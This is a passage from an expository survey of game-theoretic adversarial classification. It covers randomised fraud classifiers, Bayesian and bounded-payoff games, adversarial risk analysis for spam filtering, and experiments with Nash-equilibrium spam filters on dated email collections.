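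The resulting classifier was still robust. In the experiments, an attacker who knew the classifier made larger and larger changes, and each classifier was scored by the share of attacks it caught when it misclassified 1% of legitimate examples. The comparison included an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash model of Brückner and colleagues, and a minimax classifier descended from Globerson and Roweis's work.

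| Task | Data | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 against 3 | 784 pixels | Randomised model about equal to the Nash model |
| Handwritten digits, 6 against 7 | 784 pixels | Randomised model about equal to the minimax model |
| Spam | 75,419 emails from 2007, 1,000 words as features | Only the randomised and minimax models beat the ordinary one |
| Malware in PDF files | 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless files, 114 keywords | Randomised and minimax models clearly more robust than the other two |

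On the PDF files, the two more robust models caught slightly fewer unmodified attacks. Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the result on spam to more even weights, which force an attacker to change more words. The minimum noise in the inputs probably helps even out the weights, because it works like an extra ridge penalty. Rota Bulò and colleagues don't establish how the robustness relates to randomisation. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they are not evidence that unpredictability protects a filter.

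### One number for each type of attacker

In the bank's game, by contrast, the learner must be unpredictable. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study a general version in which the learner doesn't know what the attacker wants. Each example is a vector v of features, and a fixed share p of examples are attacks. The attacker has one of m types, with prior probabilities q₁, …, q_m. Type i gains uᵢ(v) if his attack v gets through and loses dᵢ(v) if the learner catches it. The learner loses C(v) if it flags a legitimate example v. Each type has its own payoff function, so different types can have entirely different aims, whereas in the Bayesian regression game the learner knows the targets z and is unsure only of the cost weights c_d.

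The learner may use any classifier. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible examples and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of labelling them, each of which is a classifier. A randomised strategy assigns a probability to every one.

Roussillon and Loiseau shrink the problem in two steps. First, the players' average payoffs depend only on the probability π(v) that the learner flags each example, so 1,024 numbers are enough. Second, they describe all these probabilities by one number per type, Gᵢ, the most that the learner allows type i to gain on average. An attack v gives type i an average gain of (1 − π(v))uᵢ(v) − π(v)dᵢ(v). Keeping this at or below Gᵢ requires π(v) to be at least (uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ)/(uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v)). Flagging more often than necessary only adds false alarms, so the learner uses the smallest probability that works for every type,

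π_G(v) = max{0, maxᵢ (uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ)/(uᵢ(v) + dᵢ(v))}.

It then chooses G₁, …, G_m to minimise

p Σᵢ qᵢGᵢ + (1 − p) E[C(v)π_G(v)],

where E is the average over legitimate examples. This function is convex and made up of flat pieces, so standard methods can minimise it. To apply the result, the learner draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags v if π_G(v) ≥ t. These threshold classifiers have a VC dimension of only 1.

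In the bank's game, uᵢ(v) is the amount of the payment and dᵢ(v) is zero. The best G is 100, so the bank refuses €400 payments with probability 1 − 100/400 = 3/4, as before. Suppose some fraudsters are card testers, who make a small payment to check that a stolen card works. An approved €100 payment is worth 200 to a tester and costs the bank 200. A €400 payment is worth nothing to him because the cardholder would notice it. If more than half of the fraudsters are ordinary thieves, the bank still refuses €400 payments with probability 3/4. If fewer than half are, it approves everything, because refusing payments would cost more in false alarms than it would save in thefts. With 80% thieves, the bank's average cost is 270 if it randomises and 320 under the best fixed rule, which is to refuse all €400 payments.

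The proof works because the game is essentially zero-sum. The attacker gains what the learner loses, except for losses from false alarms, which the attacker cannot affect. Adding those losses to his payoff leaves his best responses unchanged, like the adjustment for the sender's effort in Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 result. The learner's equilibrium strategy is therefore a minimax strategy against the attackers' actions, averaged over their types. It is also the best strategy to commit to, so the choice between equilibrium play and commitment makes no difference to the learner here, although it matters a great deal in the regression game.

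Roussillon and Loiseau note that the argument also works if the attacker gains a fixed fraction of what the learner loses. It does not cover a spammer whose profit has no fixed relation to the harm he does to an email provider. Compared with the regression game, their model allows much more uncertainty about the opponent but much less freedom in how the two sides' interests relate.

### Training and online learning

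A learner with a representative labelled sample doesn't need to know p, the prior or the distribution of legitimate examples. It replaces the averages in the objective with averages over N examples and solves a linear program whose size depends on N, not on the number of possible examples. The calculation uses the number of attacks by each type of attacker but ignores what those attacks looked like, because the attackers will choose new ones. The learner does need to know which type made each attack and what the attackers would gain or lose from each sampled example.

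Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the probability of finding an exact optimum approaches 1 exponentially fast as N grows. The rate depends on the game and can be very slow. Under a weaker guarantee that always applies, the expected shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

A learner without past data can adjust the numbers Gᵢ as it goes. After an attack by type i, it lowers Gᵢ and so flags that type's favourite examples more often. After a legitimate example that it had some chance of flagging, it raises the Gᵢ responsible. The steps shrink in proportion to 1/√t. If every attacker best-responds to the current strategy, the total regret after T rounds, compared with the best fixed strategy, is at most

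D²√T/2 + (√T − ½)L²,

where D measures the range of possible values of G and L limits how fast the costs change with G. Regret per round therefore falls towards zero. If the learner adjusted every π(v) separately, D² would equal the number of possible examples, which doubles with each yes-or-no feature. With the numbers Gᵢ, the bound doesn't depend on the number of features. The learner must, however, find out after each round whether it faced an attack and from which type.

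### The card-fraud game and other simulations

Roussillon and Loiseau built a game from 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The average payment was €88.35 and the largest was €25,691.16. As in the small example, a fraudster gains the amount of an approved payment, and each false alarm costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the payment. The bank flagged payments of €700 with probability about 0.9 when ℓ was 0.006 and about 0.1 when ℓ was 0.074.

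These figures follow from the formulas. Raising G by one euro costs the bank p in extra fraud and saves it (1 − p)ℓ times the share of legitimate payments above G. At the best G the two amounts are equal, so that share is p/((1 − p)ℓ), which is 29% for ℓ = 0.006 and 2.3% for ℓ = 0.074. The flagging probabilities at €700 imply that G is roughly €70 in the first case and €630 in the second. With G at €70, the bank would flag half of all €140 payments, which few customers would tolerate. Roussillon and Loiseau present the game as an illustration, not a system ready for use. The game has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't test how the learner handles unknown aims.

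Another simulation does have two types of attacker, one preferring high values and the other low ones. Examples are whole numbers from 0 to 100, and legitimate users mostly produce values near 20. When both types are equally likely, the high-value attacker can use more rewarding attacks than when he is the only type, because the learner has less reason to guard against him. When the low-value attacker makes up only 5% of attackers, he benefits in the same way and can also hide among the legitimate users.

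In an artificial version of the fraud game with 25,692 possible amounts, training on 5,000 examples came close to the optimum on average, and training on 284,807 examples reached the exact optimum every time. Training on the real payments took at most 15 minutes on a laptop.

The largest simulation had four types, 19 yes-or-no features and random payoffs between 10 and 20. Just 100 training examples gave nearly optimal results, although there were 524,288 possible examples. But this is a weak test, because only a tenth of the examples were attacks. A learner that never flagged anything would lose at most 2 per example on average, and a rough calculation puts the optimal loss only about 2% lower.

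In simulations of online play on games of this kind, the regret after 50,000 rounds was below 5,000, while the theoretical bound was at least 150,000. That bound is at least 3 per round, more than the learner could lose by never flagging anything, so it gave no useful guarantee over that period. The simulations supported the claim that regret depends on the number of types, not the number of features.

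### Attackers who probe or try again

An attacker can send many test messages and average the results to estimate π(v). This does not hurt a learner that plays its equilibrium strategy in Roussillon and Loiseau's game. A fraudster who knows that the bank refuses €400 payments three quarters of the time still gains only 100 on average from each attempt.

Probing does more damage to a fixed classifier whose owner relies on secrecy. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) compares a hidden decision tree with a publicly announced pair of trees, from which the learner draws one at random for each decision. On card-fraud data, the hidden tree did at least as well at first. Once the people being classified had pooled about 100 observations, they had identified the tree, and its accuracy fell below that of the announced pair. Against people who knew the rule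 in advance, the best pair was more accurate than the best single tree, with a maximum advantage of 8 to 15 percentage points across three datasets. The advantage appeared only when changing one's features was moderately hard, so that people could satisfy one tree but not both.

Repeating an attack until it succeeds is a more serious problem. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that a random classifier that catches an attack with probability π each time catches all N identical attempts with probability only π^N. If a fraudster tries a €400 payment four times, there is a 68% chance that the bank approves at least one. The bank's limit of 100 applies to each attempt, not to each fraudster. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) also found that attackers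 did better against a randomised defence when they repeated their probes and discarded those with inconsistent answers.

Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the random choices in advance, so that the same input always gets the same answer. For two of the three image defences they studied, the fixed version was about as robust as the random one against an ordinary attack. The third kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, compared with 88% for the random version, but alternating between three fixed patterns matched the random version. They conclude that the robustness came from parts of these defences other than the randomness.

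That conclusion does not carry over to the bank's game, where any fixed rule is worse. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the random choices in advance and taking a majority vote, partly because critical decisions should be consistent. The bank's majority vote over many draws would almost always refuse €400 payments. The fraudster would then switch to €100, and the bank's cost would rise from 250 to 300. A better remedy is to penalise retries, for instance by blocking a card after one suspicious payment. The model can represent this penalty through dᵢ(v).

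### Justifying a random decision

Two customers who make identical €400 payments may get different answers, and the bank cannot give either of them a reason for the difference. Geary and Gouk accept that this raises a question of fairness, but reply that a fixed classifier strict enough to deter manipulation also rejects some deserving people, often those least able to change their features. Randomisation can also be transparent, unlike a secret rule, because the learner can publish the probabilities.

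Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, apply the objection to fixed thresholds. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment, but a fixed threshold gives opposite results to two nearly identical applicants on either side of it. They prove that a random threshold satisfies the requirement if its probability density is low enough everywhere, and they use linear programming to find the most accurate such threshold. In the card-fraud game with G at €70, the bank would flag a payment of €140 with probability 50.0% and one of €141 with probability 50.4%.

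But this reply may not satisfy a customer whose payment the bank has refused, because it offers equal chances rather than equal outcomes. Converting the random rule into a fixed one can bring the original problem back. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) notes that an earlier conversion method typically gave similar people very different predictions. A customer also can't tell from a single refusal whether the bank drew at random with the announced probabilities. Geary and Gouk suggest that checking this may require audited or publicly verifiable randomness.

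## Where the prior comes from and what happens when it is wrong

A learner that plays the equilibrium weight of 1.015 in the one-message game with two possible senders relies on three assumptions, all doubtful for email: the learner has a prior q over the data generator's cost weights, the data generator knows q, and both players reason from q to the same equilibrium.

### The assumptions in the spam case

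A provider sees messages but not profits, and Guo and colleagues concede that a security company can hardly know exactly what attackers earn. The prior must also cover one cost weight per training message, so with 1,000 messages it is a distribution over lists of 1,000 numbers. In practice the provider has to simplify it, for example by giving all advertising messages the same weight.

Past campaigns give a provider some evidence for choosing its prior. In the quadratic game, a sender's edit divides the gap between the score and his target by 1 + c‖w‖². In the earlier example, a sender lowered a score from 1.0 to −0.26 against a filter with ‖w‖² = 0.34. A provider that had both versions of the message and knew that his target was −1 would see the gap shrink from 2 to 0.74 and could work out that c = 5. But if it thought his target was −0.5, it would infer from the same edit that c is about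 15. The provider may also never have received the original version, and the sender may have been responding to someone else's filter.

The second assumption has drawn the most criticism. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro, Gallego and Poulos object that Harsanyi's solution still requires a common prior, a single distribution over types that all players know and share. They consider this unrealistic in security, where opponents try to hide what they know. For example, a provider does not publish its estimates of spammers' profits, and a spammer who found them would not confirm or correct them.

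The third assumption requires a unique equilibrium and a sender who can work it out. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020) point out in *Playing to Learn Better* that a real adversary may be short-sighted, or may play badly for a while to mislead the learner.

A provider that keeps refitting its filter while senders adapt can reach the equilibrium even if neither side knows of a prior, which partly answers these objections. If the mail contains both types of sender in equal numbers, successive weights in the one-message game are 0.909, 1.026, 1.014 and 1.015. This works only if adaptation converges, which it does not in the game with c = 10, and if the mix of senders stays the same for long enough.

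### A false prior in the one-message game

Suppose the learner believes that c is 0 or 2 with equal probability, but the sender actually has c = 2. If the sender knows what the learner believes, he expects a weight of 1.015, and the learner's cost is 0.550. The learner does better with this false belief than if both had known that c = 2. They would then have played the equilibrium for that case, with a weight of 1.423, and the learner's cost would have been 0.718.

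The table separates what the learner knows from what the sender expects. It gives the learner's cost when c = 2.

| Weight the sender expects | Learner has the false prior and plays 1.015 | Learner knows that c = 2 and plays its best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.015 | 0.550 | 0.484 |
| 1.423 | 0.741 | 0.718 |

In each row, the learner does better if it knows the truth. Shared knowledge hurts the learner only because the sender changes its behaviour, which raises an informed learner's cost from 0.484 to 0.718.

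This is why shared information can hurt a player in a general-sum game. A single decision-maker can always ignore a new fact, but the learner in a game cannot convince the sender that it will do so, because once it knows that c = 2, it has an incentive to choose a larger weight. In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, the learner's equilibrium strategy limits its average loss whatever the sender expects, so a better-informed learner could keep that strategy and do no worse.

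The false prior acts as a weak form of commitment. Against a sender with c = 2 who sees the filter, the best weight is about 0.60, which gives a cost of 0.460. A weight of 1.015 is closer to that than 1.423 is. A learner that wrongly thought every sender was inactive would do better still, with a weight of 0.909 and a cost of 0.515. This benefit depends on the sender knowing about the mistake. If the sender assumes the learner is well informed, the false prior raises the learner's cost from 0.718 to 0.741.

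Other mistakes only raise the learner's cost. If the learner is sure that c = 2 but the sender is inactive, its cost is 0.381 instead of 0.091. An error about the sender's target z can be worse, and the prior does not cover it because the game treats z as known. Suppose the learner plays 1.015 against a sender with c = 2 who wants a prediction of −1, not 0. The sender changes the input from 1 to −0.337, the prediction is −0.342, and the learner's cost is 1.90. At the equilibrium for the correct target, the cost would be 0.978, and a model that ignored the input and always predicted 0 would have a cost of 1. A provider should therefore probably worry more about misjudging what senders want than about the exact distribution of c.

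### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios Insua and colleagues propose dropping the common prior and solving the problem from the defender's side only. In their method, adversarial risk analysis, the defender first describes what the attacker can do, what he gains and what he knows. It uses this description to set up probability distributions over the attacker's possible aims and beliefs. It then makes the forecast described earlier, drawing from these distributions and counting how often each attack comes out best for the attacker. Finally, the defender chooses the action that gives it the highest expected utility under that forecast.

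The attacker does not need to know any of these distributions. The result is advice to one player and need not be an equilibrium. For example, a learner in the one-message game might give equal probability to c = 0 and c = 2 and believe that an active sender expects plain ridge regression. It would forecast inputs of 1 and 0.377 and choose a weight of 1.026.

In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) applied the method to 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam. They recorded only whether each of 54 words was present, and assumed that a spammer could add at most one word to a message. For each incoming message, their filter lists the possible originals, which are the message itself and every version with one word removed. It simulates how often a spammer would turn each original into the message that arrived, and weights the original's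 probability by that frequency.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of mail is spam and a message contains "prize" and "meeting". In clean data, this combination appears in 0.1% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, so an ordinary filter puts the probability of spam at 14%. But 5% of spam contains "prize" but not "meeting", and in 30% of simulations the spammer adds "meeting" to such a message. If spammers don't change messages that already contain both words, the combination appears in 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.6% of the spam that arrives, and the probability that the message is spam rises to 73%.

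Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues' simulated spammer gains about 5 if a message gets through, loses about 5 if the filter catches it, and pays between 0.4 and 0.6 to add a word. They trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The comparison is with naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats words as independent within each class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports these averages:

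| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Legitimate mail blocked | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Unaltered | 88.6% | 6.8% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | Spam altered | 76.1% | 6.8% | 50% |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Spam altered | 91.9% | 1.9% | 17.7% |

(The paper prints 0.680 for the share of legitimate mail that naive Bayes blocked, but its accuracy figures fit only a value near 0.068.)

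The new filter did better on altered mail than naive Bayes did on unaltered mail, mainly because it blocked less legitimate mail. Adding a word takes the simulated spammer so little effort that he nearly always does it. A message that looks like unedited spam is then more likely to be a legitimate one that happens to resemble spam, so the filter lets it through. This inference is correct in the experiment, where the spammer's payoffs matched the averages that the filter assumed. But a real spammer who sent his messages unedited might get them through for the same reason.

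Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues also tested what happens when the filter misjudges the spammer's beliefs. They varied the spammer's estimate of the chance that the filter would catch each message, and compared their method, adversarial risk analysis, with a game-theoretic solution that assumes one fixed, commonly known estimate. When the spammer's estimate was close to the assumed one, the two methods performed about equally well, unless the filter allowed for much more uncertainty than there was. When the spammer's estimate was often far off, the game-theoretic solution got worse, while adversarial risk analysis stayed above 87% accuracy in every test. This is good evidence for modelling uncertainty about the opponent. It does not show whether adversarial risk analysis is better than a Bayesian game, which also averages over types, because the game tested had no uncertainty.

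### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict what the sender will do, the learner needs to know what filter the sender expects. This brings back the endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs that Harsanyi's common prior was meant to remove. Rios Insua and colleagues have the learner model as many levels of the hierarchy as it has information for, and put an uninformative distribution on the rest.

The stopping point matters more in some games than in others. With c equal to 0 or 2, each further level of reasoning corresponds to one more round of refitting, so a learner that stops after one level chooses 1.026 and one that continues ends at 1.015. With a known c of 10, successive levels produce the growing swings described earlier. A learner that reasons one level further than another can then choose almost four times the weight, and the method provides no basis for preferring either level.

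Even an uninformative distribution affects the learner's choice of weight. Suppose that c = 10 and the learner thinks the sender considers all weights between 0 and 2 equally likely. The sender minimises his average cost by reducing the input to 0.070, and the learner's best weight is 0.67. If the range is 0 to 4 instead, the input is 0.018 and the best weight is 0.18.

The email filter stops at the first level. It assumes that the spammer's estimate of his chance of being caught varies around the probability of spam that the filter would calculate, so he is correct on average. This shortcut is sensible, but it brings back much of the shared knowledge that the method was meant to avoid. Critics of the common prior still have the stronger argument about realism, because a provider can at least state and vary its own guesses about a spammer, but has no comparable way to check what the spammer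 believes about the provider's prior.

### Later work

For each incoming message, the email filter simulates attacks on every possible original. If the spammer may change any of n words, there are 2ⁿ possible alterations. The filter also needs a model of how each class generates its messages, which many modern classifiers lack. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) offers two remedies. One uses approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates data and keeps the simulations that resemble what was observed. The other, for large differentiable models, simulates the attacks during training, so the classifier doesn't need to simulate them in use.

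Naveiro Flores's doctoral thesis, *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático* (2020), is closer to the Bayesian regression game. It extends gradient methods for leader-follower games to a learner that is unsure of the attacker's costs, and tests them on wine data with different means and variances for those costs.

Since the survey by Ríos Insua and colleagues appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2023, researchers have looked more closely at models that are themselves Bayesian. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) designs attacks on such models, including attacks that change specific predictions. Reporting uncertainty does not by itself protect a model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes the attacker as a random channel that turns clean inputs into altered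 ones, and derives one defence for training and another for when the model is in use. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over random noise, are limiting cases of this framework, so a worst-case learner is one with an extreme belief about the channel.

### Payoffs in a bounded set

A learner that cannot defend any particular prior might specify only a range. In 2006, Aghassi and Bertsimas proposed games in which players know a bounded set of possible payoffs but have no distribution over it. Aghassi's MIT thesis, *Robust optimization, game theory, and variational inequalities*, presents the model as a relaxation of Harsanyi's assumptions. Each player minimises his worst-case cost over the set, given the other players' strategies. Unlike in ordinary minimax play, the sender still pursues his own aim, and only the strength of his motive is uncertain.

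In the one-message game, suppose the learner knows only that c lies between 0 and 2. The sender's strategy then gives inputs between 1 and 1/(1 + 2w²). At the equilibrium, the most active sender is the worst case, so the learner chooses a weight of 1.423, as it would if it were certain that c was 2. Its loss is 0.718 against the most active sender and 0.381 against an inactive one. Both losses are lower in the Bayesian equilibrium with even odds, at 0.550 and 0.103. Preparing for the most active sender increases the learner's worst-case loss because the sender expects that preparation.

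The learner's weight now depends on the bound it sets on c, as it did before on the prior. If the learner allows c to be as high as 10, its weight falls to 0.932 and its worst-case loss rises to 0.904. The common-knowledge problem remains, since the sender must know the set of allowed values and the learner's rule to predict the weight.

### Learning the type from repeated play

A provider faces spammers every day and could try to learn their types. In Dasgupta and colleagues' game, the learner has three neural networks that classify restaurant and shop reviews as positive or negative. It trains one on clean text and hardens the other two against text in which an attacker has replaced one or two characters. The attacker's type is the number of characters he replaces, from zero to three. The game assumes that hardened networks take more resources to use, so the learner tries to use them only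 when it expects an attack.

The learner estimates how common each type is by playing repeatedly against a simulated attacker. After each trial, it updates its beliefs either from the observed frequencies or by Bayes' rule. Both methods came close to the true distribution within about six trials. In a second experiment, 98% of queries were of the same type. The table compares the accuracy of two fixed choices with that of the learner's own selection, under one of the two selection rules Dasgupta and colleagues tried.

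| Characters replaced | Always the unhardened network | Always the most hardened network | Learner's selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| 1 | 86.8% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 75.0% | 72.2% |

Selecting among the networks was never more accurate than always using the most hardened one, so its only advantage is the lower cost of the other two. The learner also trained against its own model of the attacker, in which it could count how often each type appeared. The experiment shows that the updates recover a distribution the researchers had put into the simulation. A provider would have to infer types from live mail, and Bollini and colleagues' result for unknown followers suggests how hard that can be when the learner sees only actions.

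*Adversarial Machine Learning* gives an example of learning from an opponent's actual moves. Two players repeatedly choose whether to yield or stand firm. If only one stands firm, that player receives 1 and the other receives −2. If both stand firm, each receives −4. When both players used a standard learning rule that ignores the opponent, play converged to a poor outcome. A player that tracked how often the opponent had yielded reached its preferred outcome, standing firm while the opponent yields.

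Learning the sender's type does not always help the learner, for the same reason that shared information can hurt. In the one-message game with c equal to 0 or 2, a single altered message reveals that the sender is active. If both sides then play the equilibrium for c = 2, the learner's cost rises from 0.550 to 0.718 in each later round and the sender's from 0.673 to 0.802. The sender reveals himself anyway, because he could hide only by leaving his messages unaltered, which would cost him at least 1.65 per round. With more types, he might benefit from imitating a slightly less active sender.

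The four approaches need different knowledge:

| Approach | What the learner must know | What the sender must know |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian equilibrium | The sender's targets and a prior over his cost weights | The same prior and the learner's costs, unless he can observe or learn the filter |
| Adversarial risk analysis | Distributions over the sender's payoffs and over his beliefs about the filter | Nothing in particular, but his behaviour should resemble the simulations |
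| Game with a bounded payoff set | The limits of the set | The same limits, and that the learner plans for the worst case |
| Learning from repeated play | The possible types, and enough feedback to tell them apart | Nothing in advance, but his behaviour must stay stable while the learner learns |

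## What experiments on spam data show about equilibrium models

Three early studies of the simultaneous game, from 2012, 2013 and 2021, tested whether an equilibrium model predicts better than an ordinary one. All three used linear models. Some tests applied a filter to mail that real senders wrote later. Others applied it to messages that a computer had altered as the game's data generator would, and the results of these tests depend much more on the game's assumptions.

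### Four collections of mail

The 2012 study by Brückner and colleagues used the same four collections as the 2011 commitment experiment:

| Collection | Messages | Period | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 | Mail from an email service provider |
| Mailing lists | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 | Public mailing lists, plus spam from a trap address |
| Private | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 | The researchers' own mail and newsletters |
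| TREC 2007 | 75,496 | April to July 2007 | A public benchmark |

The study tested Nash logistic regression, an equilibrium filter in which both players have a logistic loss, and the Nash support vector machine, an equilibrium filter in which both have a smoothed hinge loss. In both games, the data generator's loss favors a low score for every message, because legitimate senders also want their mail delivered. The study compared these filters with ordinary logistic regression, an ordinary support vector machine, and a worst-case support vector machine designed for an opponent who deletes up to 25 words from each spam message. Each filter used only which words a message contained, and learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest mail.

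### Mail altered by a simulated sender

Brückner and colleagues could not be certain that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium, so they first simulated a sender who does. The learner computed its equilibrium filter from one sample of 400 messages. The sender computed an equilibrium from a different sample of 400 and altered those messages accordingly. The researchers then scored the filters on the sender's messages before and after the edits, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average F-measure, where 1 is perfect.

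| Collection | Sender | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression | Support vector machine | Nash support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Passive | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.939 |
| Provider | Equilibrium | 0.912 | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | Passive | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Mailing lists | Equilibrium | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private | Passive | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
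| Private | Equilibrium | 0.903 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | Passive | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| TREC 2007 | Equilibrium | 0.955 | 0.961 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

The equilibrium filters did better on altered mail in every collection, but they did worse when the sender was passive. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression gained 0.013 over ordinary logistic regression when the sender was active and lost 0.033 when he was passive. By the insurance calculation used earlier for the strict filter, it was worth using only if the chance of an active sender exceeded 33/46, or 72%. On the mailing lists it gained 0.018 and lost 0.003, so the break-even chance was 14%.

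The simulated sender had the cost function the learner assumed, so these gains show what an equilibrium filter achieves when its model of the sender is right. The sender was also responding to an equilibrium filter fitted to his own sample. Ordinary logistic regression was therefore tested on edits designed to get past a different filter, and a spammer who had probed the logistic regression filter itself might have done more damage.

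### Later mail from real senders

In the second test, Brückner and colleagues scored the filters on 80 blocks of later mail, without a simulated sender, and counted significant wins and losses as in the 2011 experiment.

| Method | Wins–losses against support vector machine | Against logistic regression | Against worst-case support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57–8 | 59–5 | 57–5 |
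| Nash support vector machine | 65–2 | 71–2 | 57–3 |
| Worst-case support vector machine | 20–30 | 29–19 | – |

The equilibrium filters had their clearest advantage on the provider's mail. The methods performed about equally on TREC 2007, probably because, as Brückner and colleagues suggest, the mail hardly changed in three months. One would expect this pattern if the equilibrium filters help by anticipating change.

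The result for the worst-case filter is weaker evidence against worst-case training than it seems. The filter assumes an opponent who can only delete words, while the equilibrium sender can also add them, so the methods differ in more than the sender's aim. A comparison in Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 paper better isolates the effect of that aim. Two of its commitment models have the same loss for the learner and the same kind of penalty on editing, but one assumes a hostile sender and the other a sender who wants his mail delivered. The model with the second sender won on 48 blocks and lost on 9.

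The ranking of the baselines was less stable. In the 2011 paper, logistic regression beat the ordinary support vector machine on 44 blocks and lost on 6. In the 2012 paper, which used the same collections and training samples of the same size, it won on 2 and lost on 40. The ranking of ordinary methods evidently depends on details of the set-up, but Nash logistic regression was well ahead of both in each paper.

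The 80 blocks are also not independent, since they come from only four collections and neighbouring blocks may contain the same spam campaigns. Each significance test compares 20 filters trained on different samples, so it measures how much the outcome varies with the choice of training messages, not how much it would vary with different senders or years.

### Other reasons the equilibrium filters might win

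The filters were trained on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, but Brückner's thesis reports that between 65% and 77% of the mail in these collections was spam. This mismatch may have favoured the equilibrium filters even if senders had changed nothing. A filter trained to allow for a fall in spam scores will tend to flag more borderline messages, which helps its F-measure more when spam is common.

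For example, suppose filter A catches 90% of spam and blocks 4% of legitimate mail, while filter B catches 94% and blocks 9%. With equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, A has the slightly higher F-measure, at 0.928 compared with 0.926. If 70% of messages are spam, B has the higher F-measure, at 0.950 compared with 0.939. The test with the simulated sender cannot rule out this explanation because it used balanced samples. A baseline with a threshold adjusted for the true share of spam would have helped to test it.

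Much of the change in the mail may also have been unrelated to evading filters. In an experiment in Brückner's thesis, the learner was given 400 unlabelled messages from each later block before fitting its filter, and it gave more weight to old training messages that resembled them. This method did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression only on the mailing lists. Brückner suggests that new campaigns covered new subjects, so that a filter trained on advertisements for watches would later have to classify advertisements for drugs, and reweighting the old spam could not supply the missing examples.

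A filter that works on new subjects is useful, but its success would not confirm that senders behave as the game assumes. The test on later mail is still the best evidence that the equilibrium filters help against real change, because the model had no influence on how those senders behaved. The test supports the practical claim that these filters lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones, but gives much less support to the claim that they do so because spammers play an equilibrium.

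The practical benefit may also be small for a large provider. When Brückner and colleagues varied the training sample from 50 to 3,200 messages, the advantage of the equilibrium filters shrank as the sample grew. The line-search algorithm took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. Brückner notes that real filters learn from millions of messages with hundreds of thousands of features, which is more data than some of his methods can handle.

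### Checking the game's assumptions

Brückner and colleagues also tested the assumption that the game has a single equilibrium, because an equilibrium filter is hard to justify if there are several. They ran their algorithms from random starting points and compared the results. Every run ended at the same point when the penalties satisfied the condition for a unique equilibrium, and also when the product of the two penalties was as little as a quarter of the required value. With much smaller penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria. The sufficient condition is therefore stricter than necessary on this data, but the penalties still cannot be arbitrarily small.

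In equilibrium, the model's sender left legitimate messages almost unchanged, as in the 2011 experiment. On the provider's mail, the sender in Nash logistic regression added about 23 words to each spam message and deleted about 31, but made fewer than two changes to each legitimate one. The other collections showed the same contrast. The small number of edits to legitimate mail fits how its senders behave, since most of them don't try to evade filters. The study did not compare the edits to spam with those that spammers actually made, but the dated collections would allow this. For instance, one could compute the equilibrium from the 2007 mail and check whether the words that the model's sender adds became more common in the spam of 2008.

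Brückner and colleagues could not estimate the sender's penalty for editing from the spam data. They trained filters on the oldest 2,000 messages and tried to choose both players' penalties by testing on the next 2,000. This worked for the learner's penalty, but the sender's penalty had almost no effect on the F-measure for those messages. They concluded that the most recent training data were still too different from the later mail. In all four collections, they set the sender's penalty to 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, values that had generally done best over a wide range of learner's penalties.

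In the notation of the Bayesian game, those values correspond to c = 0.25 and c = 1 for every message, because only the ratio of the sender's stake to his editing penalty affects his behaviour. The learner in that game needs a distribution over such weights, which may differ between messages. If labelled mail from the following months could not determine a single value, it is unlikely to determine that distribution. A provider would need other evidence, such as successive versions of the same campaign.

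### Attackers drawn from the prior

Brückner's thesis ended by proposing an extension to Bayesian games, and in 2013 Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian equilibrium with the Nash equilibrium, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. These comparisons show how much a learner loses by ignoring its uncertainty about the sender (Nash), assuming the worst (minimax) or ignoring the sender altogether (linear regression).

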